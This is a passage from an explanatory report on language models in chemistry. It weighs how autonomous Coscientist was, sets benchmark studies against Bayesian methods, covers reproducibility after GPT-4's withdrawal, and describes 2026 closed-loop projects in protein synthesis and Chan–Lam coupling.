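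The full and alias versions often gave similar results, which is evidence against memorisation, although the amino acids in the protein and peptide tasks kept their names in both. Chemical information helped on average, but not reliably. Compared with the blind version, it was worth about one extra batch of experiments, or five in the palladium tasks, and the margin of error included zero. Sometimes it made the choice of experiments worse. For example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the ligand that gave the best results.

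No set-up decisively beat the average of the statistical methods across all seven datasets. With the full information, language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, the solar-cell molecules and the peptides, but not on either of the palladium reactions.

Akke and colleagues also dropped a dataset of perovskites, a class of crystalline materials, because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. They passed over the Suzuki reaction partly because the models "appeared to know" it well. The Suzuki data behind the 2023 result may therefore have been an unusually favourable test for GPT-4.

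### Why the two later studies disagree

The subject matter explains some of the difference. Five of the seven datasets that Akke and colleagues used don't involve the well-studied organic reactions on which language models did best in the Carnegie Mellon tests. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the two groups also got different results on Buchwald–Hartwig reactions. MacKnight and colleagues found a large lead for language models on that type of reaction, while Akke's group, which had one among its palladium datasets, found no lead over the best statistical method.

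The baselines probably matter more. MacKnight and colleagues used one general-purpose software package for all their Bayesian methods. Akke and colleagues started from statistical models that other researchers had designed and tuned for each dataset, and replaced them when they found better ones. Those baselines are much harder to beat. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the language models, since a chemist starting on a new reaction has no tuned model to use.

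The length of the game matters too, because a statistical method has almost no data early on, while a language model can start from what it learned in training. The Carnegie Mellon games ended after 20 experiments. Akke's palladium campaigns ran to 50, in ten batches of five, which gave the statistical methods more data to learn from.

The two studies also scored methods differently. MacKnight and colleagues compared the best result at the end of each game. Akke and colleagues scored how quickly a method improved over the whole campaign and, separately, how many of the top 2% of candidates it found. A method that quickly finds one good answer and then stays close to it would do well on MacKnight's measure but badly on the count of top candidates.

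The language models behaved roughly this way in Akke's tests. They kept proposing candidates similar to ones they had already tried, even when they wrote that they meant to explore. MacKnight and colleagues had reported that language models explore more than Bayesian methods, but they measured exploration by how evenly a game used the available ligands, bases and other options. A model that changes one ingredient at a time can work through many options even though each new experiment is similar to an earlier one.

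Both groups used existing data. MacKnight and colleagues say the crucial next step is to test language models in real campaigns where nobody knows the best result beforehand, which would require a chemist or a closed-loop laboratory to run the reactions.

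## How autonomous was it, and what did it show about AI-driven science?

Coscientist worked out the details of two real reactions and wrote the program that ran them, without anyone approving its choices. But people chose the reactions, stocked the robot and carried the plates, and Coscientist did not use the laboratory results to plan another reaction. The *Nature* paper's more cautious term, "semi-autonomous", is about right.

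### What the researchers claimed

When the paper came out, Gomes said this was the first time a non-organic intelligence had planned, designed and executed such a complex reaction. Duffy, writing for the university, made the broader claim that such a system had for the first time designed, planned and executed "a chemistry experiment".

The broader claim to be first is wrong. In 2020, for example, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that spent eight days looking for better photocatalysts, with an algorithm choosing each batch of experiments based on the results so far. Boiko and colleagues cite that work. Gomes's version is easier to defend, but it depends on what counts as planning, because an algorithm had also previously chosen Suzuki reactions for a robot to run. The headline in Chemistry World's *All LLM articles* limits the "first" to lab assistants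 powered by GPT-4, which avoids the problem.

In the preprint's abstract and conclusions, Boiko and colleagues called the system autonomous without qualification. In the *Nature* paper, they described a "proof of concept" that worked "(semi-)autonomously", but they kept "autonomous" in the title and used both terms in the abstract.

### Who did what

Autonomy is about who makes the decisions, and automation is about who does the physical work. The cross-coupling experiment had some of each:

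| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People |
| Choosing the stock solutions and laying out the plate | People |
| Choosing reagents and proportions for each reaction | Coscientist |
| Calculating volumes, writing and correcting the program | Coscientist |
| Dispensing, heating and shaking | The OT-2 robot |
| Moving the plates | People |
| Analysing the products | Apparently people |
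| Choosing the next experiment | Nobody, as the experiment ended there |

According to Chemistry World, the prompt told Coscientist where each reagent was on the plate, and Coscientist designed the procedures in less than four minutes.

Boiko and colleagues concede that the set-up was not fully automated, but write that "no human decision-making was involved". That is true only of the middle rows of the table. By choosing eleven suitable substances, the researchers had already ruled out most of the ways the experiment could fail. A student working from a stocked shelf still designs an experiment, but can also notice that something is missing and order it.

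Coscientist had outside help with the science in two other tasks. It received a hint about how colours absorb light, and Emerald's software chose the settings for the caffeine analysis.

In the *Nature* paper's account of the cross-coupling experiments, Coscientist had no part in analysing the products. The results did not go back to the Planner, so Coscientist could not respond to a poor yield by trying another base. Gomes, however, told Chemistry World that Coscientist plans experiments, executes them and analyses the results, and that this end-to-end framework makes it different.

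Coscientist analysed real measurements in the colour task, which ended once it had named the colours. In the optimisation game, it used each result to choose its next move, but the results came from a table. The team had therefore tested most parts of a closed loop (a set-up in which real results decide the next experiment without a person choosing it), but never all of them together on a chemical reaction. A closed-loop system could have caught the air bubble in the caffeine run and repeated the injection.

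### What earlier robots could already do

Closed loops were in use well before Coscientist. The best-known early example is Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, 14 years before the Coscientist paper. Adam studied yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to suggest which genes might be responsible, chose yeast strains that lacked those genes, and tested each suggestion by measuring how the strains grew with and without particular nutrients. King's group confirmed some of Adam's conclusions with manual experiments, so the robot had contributed new scientific knowledge.

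An even closer comparison is a 2022 paper in *Science* by Angello and colleagues on Suzuki reactions. They wanted conditions that would work for many starting materials, particularly ring-shaped fragments containing atoms such as nitrogen, which are often hard to couple. A robot ran a batch of reactions, a statistical model learned from the yields, and an algorithm chose the next batch where the model's predictions were most uncertain. The conditions they found gave twice the average yield of a widely used standard recipe.

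Unlike Coscientist, both systems learned from their own experiments and found something new. But their builders designed each one around a single problem. People had to encode the yeast model for Adam and decide which reactions and conditions the Suzuki system could consider. Neither could have taken a request for a different kind of experiment, read the manual for an unfamiliar instrument and written the code to run that instrument.

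Coscientist's main advance was its flexibility, at least for simple experiments. The same basic design handled food colouring, liquid chromatography and palladium chemistry, with changes mainly to the prompt, tools and documentation. Ana Laura Dias and Tiago Rodrigues made a similar point in a commentary for *Nature*, writing that chemistry automation had concentrated on robots that carry out jobs, while Coscientist could also plan the jobs from a simple prompt.

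It also fits the problem Gomes set out to solve, because a system that writes laboratory code would be useful to chemists even if it never produced an original idea.

### Objections and replies

Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto, who co-authored the 2022 Suzuki paper, was enthusiastic about Coscientist. He told Chemistry World that it resembled an assistant he and other chemists had envisioned in 2018, and that it showed that data from the internet was enough to plan reactions. He also liked that it used established laboratory equipment, whereas his own group had recently connected GPT-3 to less established, humanoid-like robots.

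But he pointed out that Coscientist had not produced any published discoveries, and he wanted evidence that it was "very robust". Both reservations were fair, since the reactions were standard and the main article shows the products of one Suzuki mixture and one Sonogashira mixture. To test robustness, the team would have had to start from the same prompt many times, run every resulting program on the robot and count the failures.

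Months after the experiments in the paper, Gomes said that his group had just run more than 1,000 reactions in a weekend. With Coscientist leading the effort, they were building what he called the largest dataset of experimental reactions with kinetics (measurements of how fast reactions go). This could be strong evidence of robustness, but the article doesn't give the number of failed reactions or how often someone had to step in. It is also weak evidence of discovery, because a robot can run a thousand reactions without finding anything unexpected.

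Gomes said that "absolutely nothing prevents you from running Coscientist fully autonomously", which may well be true of the software. But he also said that running it this way is safe for work people have done hundreds of times, and that a person should stay involved when a new task carries unknown risks. Such new tasks are also the most likely to lead to a discovery.

Later descriptions disagree about how autonomous the system was. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reviewed the use of language models in catalysis in *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*. They judged that most studies so far were proofs of concept that relied on narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and "substantial human oversight". For Coscientist, they noted that people defined the tasks, set the safety limits and provided the checks. They also credited it with "closed-loop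 optimization in scoped settings", which is too generous if closing the loop requires running new experiments, because Coscientist's optimization looked up yields in a table.

The *Nature* paper reports no experiment in which Coscientist optimised cross-couplings from start to finish with no human intervention in the experimental loop. *Coscientist (CMU)*, an entry in Scripps AI Enablement's online catalogue, credits the system with doing so and lists it as "fully autonomous". The entry seems to combine three separate demonstrations: the reactions on the OT-2, the optimisation game and the SLL code for the cloud laboratory.

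### Could another group repeat the work?

Boiko and colleagues did not publish the full system, citing safety. They said they would release all the data, code and prompts only after the US had developed regulations for AI and its scientific applications, but they didn't give a date or specify which regulations would be enough. Scripps AI Enablement lists the code as available on request.

The paper's reviewers could use Coscientist through a web application to check the claims. Everyone else got a simpler version, which the authors say may not produce the same results. They add that other groups could reproduce the outcomes with publicly available software for building agents.

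The caution was reasonable because the system had offered synthesis plans for some of the drugs and chemical weapons in the misuse test, but it weakens Duffy's statement that the work is "fully traceable and reproducible". Coscientist records every step, so someone with the logs can trace what it did. To repeat the work, an outside group also needs the prompts, because small changes in a prompt can change what a language model does.

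It needs the model as well, and OpenAI has withdrawn it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the remaining standard version for 23 October. By November, OpenAI no longer included GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with its removal in October. (OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown date.)

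Anyone with the reagents can still repeat the chemistry, and a group could rebuild the system around a newer model. If the new version worked, this would show that the design was sound, but not how reliable the original was. To check the original's reliability, including whether GPT-4 really never chose the wrong coupling partner, researchers would now need the original logs.

### A closed loop for making proteins

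In 2026, OpenAI reported two projects in which a language model learned from large numbers of real experiments. The first, reported in February in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), was with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells, so researchers don't need to grow living cells for each protein. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, which makes it hard to improve by intuition.

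GPT-5 designed plates of different mixtures, and software rejected any design the laboratory could not run. Ginkgo's robots prepared the rest and measured how much protein each mixture made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. After six rounds, the best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the technical paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, gives a fuller account of what people did. Their everyday work was mostly preparing reagents and loading and unloading the machines, but they also made changes that affected the results. GPT-5's notes on the first round showed that identical mixtures were giving very different amounts of protein, so staff reformulated several stock solutions. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA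 design and improved the cell extract.

Before the fourth round, they also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the preprint describing the previous record. Performance then jumped, but because all of this changed at about the same time, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, likewise cautions against giving AI all the credit.

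GPT-5 did contribute chemical ideas. Before seeing the preprint, it suggested several ingredients that had been critical to the earlier record, including ribose and potassium phosphate. But the $422 figure comes from 2 mL tubes, which staff tested by hand. The same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein in the small wells of the automated plates.

The size of the project is uncertain. OpenAI's post reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, while Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480. By either count, the loop was real and far larger than anything in the Coscientist paper, though it covered only one protein and one type of cell extract.

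### A new result in organic chemistry

The second project is closer to Coscientist's field. In OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), GPT-5.4 worked with Maria, an AI system and automated laboratory built by the company Molecule.one. The reaction was a Chan–Lam coupling, which joins carbon to nitrogen and usually gives low yields with primary sulfonamides. These compounds matter because many medicines contain a sulfonamide group.

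Scientists wrote prompts asking for ways to improve important types of reaction, and the system generated and ranked thousands of proposals. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked ones and chose four to test in the laboratory. In the most successful one, GPT-5.4 suggested adding mild oxidants such as TEMPO. Maria turned the idea into detailed experiments, ran them and sent back the results, which the system used to plan a second round.

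The two rounds totaled 10,080 reactions. Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated 14 of the combinations by hand at a larger scale. TEMPO improved the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. An average of 25% is still low, but the improvement was new and other chemists can use it. Of the other three proposals, two worked in Maria's laboratory and one didn't.

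OpenAI calls this "near-autonomous, not fully autonomous". People steered the model between stages, chose the proposals, prepared reagents and corrected some experimental details. For example, they ruled out the solvent DMSO because they thought it might react with some of the stronger oxidants.

Molecule.one's project lead, writing as sjastrzebski in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, adds that GPT-5.4 did not predict that TEMPO would help much and proposed it as a probe of how the reaction works. The system could test an unlikely idea because it could run many experiments. With fewer, it would probably have given TEMPO a low priority. He also found some of the model's chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic. The discovery therefore owed a lot to the laboratory's capacity as well as to the language model.

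This is the kind of result that Aspuru-Guzik had found missing in 2023, although it came from a different system with a much larger laboratory. Molecule.one has since repeated the approach with Google's Gemini 4. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* describes a new one-pot (single-vessel) process that Gemini 4 and Maria conceived and validated in 31 days.

### What people still have to fix

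Automated laboratories also need people when something breaks. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials. If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem.

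A wrong conclusion is harder to catch than an error that stops the machines. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.
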